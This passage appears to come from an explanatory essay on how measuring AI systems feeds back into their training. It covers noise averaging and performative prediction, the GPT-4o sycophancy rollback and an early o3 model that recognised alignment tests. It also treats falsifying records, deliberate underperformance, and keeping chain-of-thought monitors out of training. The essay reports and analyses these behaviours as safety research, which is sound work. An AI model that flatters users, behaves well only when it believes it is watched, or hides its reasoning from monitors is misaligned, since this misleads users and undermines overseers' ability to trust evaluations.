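Moving the measurement halfway towards 10% is the same kind of correction as for regression to the mean. It halves the developer's reaction, so a b of 0.9 has the effect of a b of 0.45. Averaging works well because high and low rates tend to alternate in this loop and partly cancel each other out.

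Averaging can even stabilize an unstable loop. With b = 1.2, responding to the latest measurement makes the swings grow without limit, but responding to the average of the last two keeps their standard deviation at about 1.8 points. Similarly, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining prediction models on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reached a stable point in a broader class of problems than using the latest data alone, and did so faster in their experiments.

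The drawback of averaging is a slower response to real changes. Suppose users start making harder requests, which raises the true failure rate from 10% to 15%. With b = 0.5, the next version's rate will be 12.5% on average if the developer responds to the latest measurement, and 14.4% if the developer responds to the average of the last four. For a chatbot that gives 100,000 replies a month, the slower response means about 1,900 more harmful replies in that month.

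Moving each measurement towards 10% makes the failure rate settle at 14.0% instead of 13.3%, because 10% is no longer the right average.

The best compromise depends on how noisy the test is, how often the true rate shifts, and how strong the feedback is. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compared deploying a model after every update with making several updates between deployments. They found that either can do better, depending on how strongly the model affects the data.

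The size of the swings in this example depends on strong assumptions. Real developers don't follow a fixed formula, and they may keep safety training in place after a good result. If improvements carry over from one version to the next, a lucky test may slow further progress without making the failure rate rise again.

### When feedback is too strong for ordinary refitting

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence on the data is large. In Hardt's main example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. A simple version of the relationship is

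watch time = quality + k × prediction

Quality is the part of the watch time that the model doesn't affect, which Hardt calls the *stable signal*. If k is 1 or more, repeated refitting makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty δ for large predictions, which changes each refit to

new prediction = (quality + k × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

The predictions now settle whenever k is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes them settle however strong the feedback is. The penalty is a form of regularization, like the one METR removed from its time-horizon fits. Here it has the same effect as moving the chatbot's measured failure rate towards its average.

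Suppose two videos have qualities of 10 and 5 minutes, k is 1.5 and δ is 1. The predictions settle at 20 and 10 minutes, which ranks the videos correctly but is only half the 40 and 20 minutes that people watch. This happens even if the platform starts with the wrong ranking. If it first predicts 5 minutes for the better video and 10 for the worse one, the order is correct after two refits.

The wrong values still matter when there is a fixed limit. If a rule applied to every video that people watch for more than 30 minutes, the platform's prediction of 20 minutes would wrongly exempt the first video.

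The ranking is also reliable only if the feedback is about equally strong for every video. If k is 0.5 for the better video and 1.5 for the worse one, the predictions settle in the wrong order, at 6.7 and 10 minutes. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and they show that the settled predictions can then rank the videos differently from the stable signal.

Hardt also shows how to use three successive models to calculate the strength of the feedback. In the chatbot example without noise, the true failure rate went from 14% to 8% and then to 11%. The second change was −0.5 times the first, which gives b = 0.5. But if each measurement had 2 points of noise, each measured change would have 2.8 points of noise, and the developer could learn very little from a single ratio.

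The paper is entirely theoretical, and most of its results describe averages over unlimited data. One result includes noise and applies to a model that makes a small update after each observation. The model's average squared error shrinks to zero if the updates get smaller at a suitable rate. If the updates stay the same size, Hardt can guarantee only that the error stays below a limit that rises with the noise.

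### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

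The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. Training then made highly rewarded kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

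This is the clearest documented case here in which acting on a measure changed the behaviour being measured. The ratings estimated how much users liked different replies, and training on them probably helped make the replies more agreeable. It also illustrates Goodhart's law, because a reply can please someone without being good for them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

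A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, since it would have measured the same short-term approval more precisely. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and training had already pushed those ratings up. The test therefore wasn't an independent check, even though it used new conversations.

It is less certain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model uses memory and added fresher data. The company doesn't report training the same model without the ratings, which would have separated their effect from that of the other changes.

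OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This rule would probably have stopped the update. But testers' impressions are noisy too, and if they often feel that something is slightly off, the rule will also delay some harmless updates.

### When a model recognises a test

Training can also make a test less informative even when no one trains the model on that test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported an example in September 2025, and OpenAI analysed it further on its alignment research blog in March 2026. The example involved an early version of o3 that OpenAI was training to solve harder problems and had not yet given any safety training.

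The researchers gave the model tests of *alignment*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One gave it a reason to falsify records, and another a reason to underperform deliberately. They also read its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. As training progressed, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to just over 20%. On capability tests, it stayed at zero.

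This could distort a safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured failure rate will be 9.8%. If it recognises 20%, the rate will be 8.4%. The score improves even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real.

OpenAI's results were less clear-cut. In many of the alignment tests, the model misbehaved about as often after this stage of training as before it, or more often. It sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested but misidentified which behaviour the test rewarded. The measured failure rates therefore didn't become falsely reassuring in this run, but the measurement got worse because more of the results came from a model that was reasoning about the test.

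The model's reasoning did change, though OpenAI hadn't trained it on these tests. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how a task will be marked helps a model earn reward in general. The change didn't come from anyone acting on the model's alignment scores, so it isn't an example of the performative loop that Perdomo and colleagues describe.

A feedback loop could develop if a company turned misbehaviour it caught in real use into new tests and then improved its models until they passed. OpenAI warns that this might keep favouring models that behave well only when they think someone is watching.

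Later training, which included safety training, made the results even harder to interpret. On the test about falsifying records, the model's misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it reasoned about monitoring or marking fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI says it can't yet tell these explanations apart.

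### Keeping a measure out of training

A chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's final answer, but it may stop doing so if training rewards reasoning that looks good. A model could then earn the reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts while acting just as badly. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during training.

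Hiding the chain of thought is meant to stop the model from adapting to the monitor. This precaution resembles using a held-out set, though the purpose of a held-out set is to protect an estimate from lucky selection.

Keeping the two separate is difficult in practice. In some reinforcement learning (RL, or training by reward) of recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally read the chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI published an analysis with evidence that this did not damage its ability to monitor its models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. The episode therefore shows that the separation can fail, but not that the failure made the models harder to monitor.

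Even with perfect separation during training, feedback can still occur when developers use the monitor's reports to decide which model to keep. Suppose that out of ten trained models, seven misbehave and reveal it in their reasoning, one misbehaves without revealing it, and two behave well. If the developer discards the seven and picks one of the others at random, the chance of getting a model that misbehaves falls from 80% to 33%, but the monitor can't detect the misbehaviour that remains. To detect it, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as watching what the model does in a setting it doesn't recognise as a test.

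### How to look for the effect of noise

None of these cases isolates measurement noise as the cause. The GPT-4o update seems to have followed a real preference for agreeable replies, and o3's awareness of tests grew during training on other tasks. The accidental grading was a failure to keep information separate.

An experiment could isolate the effect of noise by running two copies of a training process that start from the same model and use the same rule for responding to test results. The researchers would add random errors to the results in only one copy, then compare the true failure rates over many rounds and many repeats. Hu and Tang also varied the amount of noise, but in their loops it affected which version to keep, not how strongly a developer responded to a failure rate.

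A developer with a long record of past versions could also calculate the correlation between each measured failure rate and the next. If the developer reacts to each measurement as the formula describes, high and low rates will tend to alternate, as in the chatbot example, and the correlation will be −b. If the true rate is fixed and each test uses fresh questions, the correlation will be close to zero. With 20 versions, the estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.2, so a value of −0.5 would probably be distinguishable from zero, but a value of −0.2 would not.
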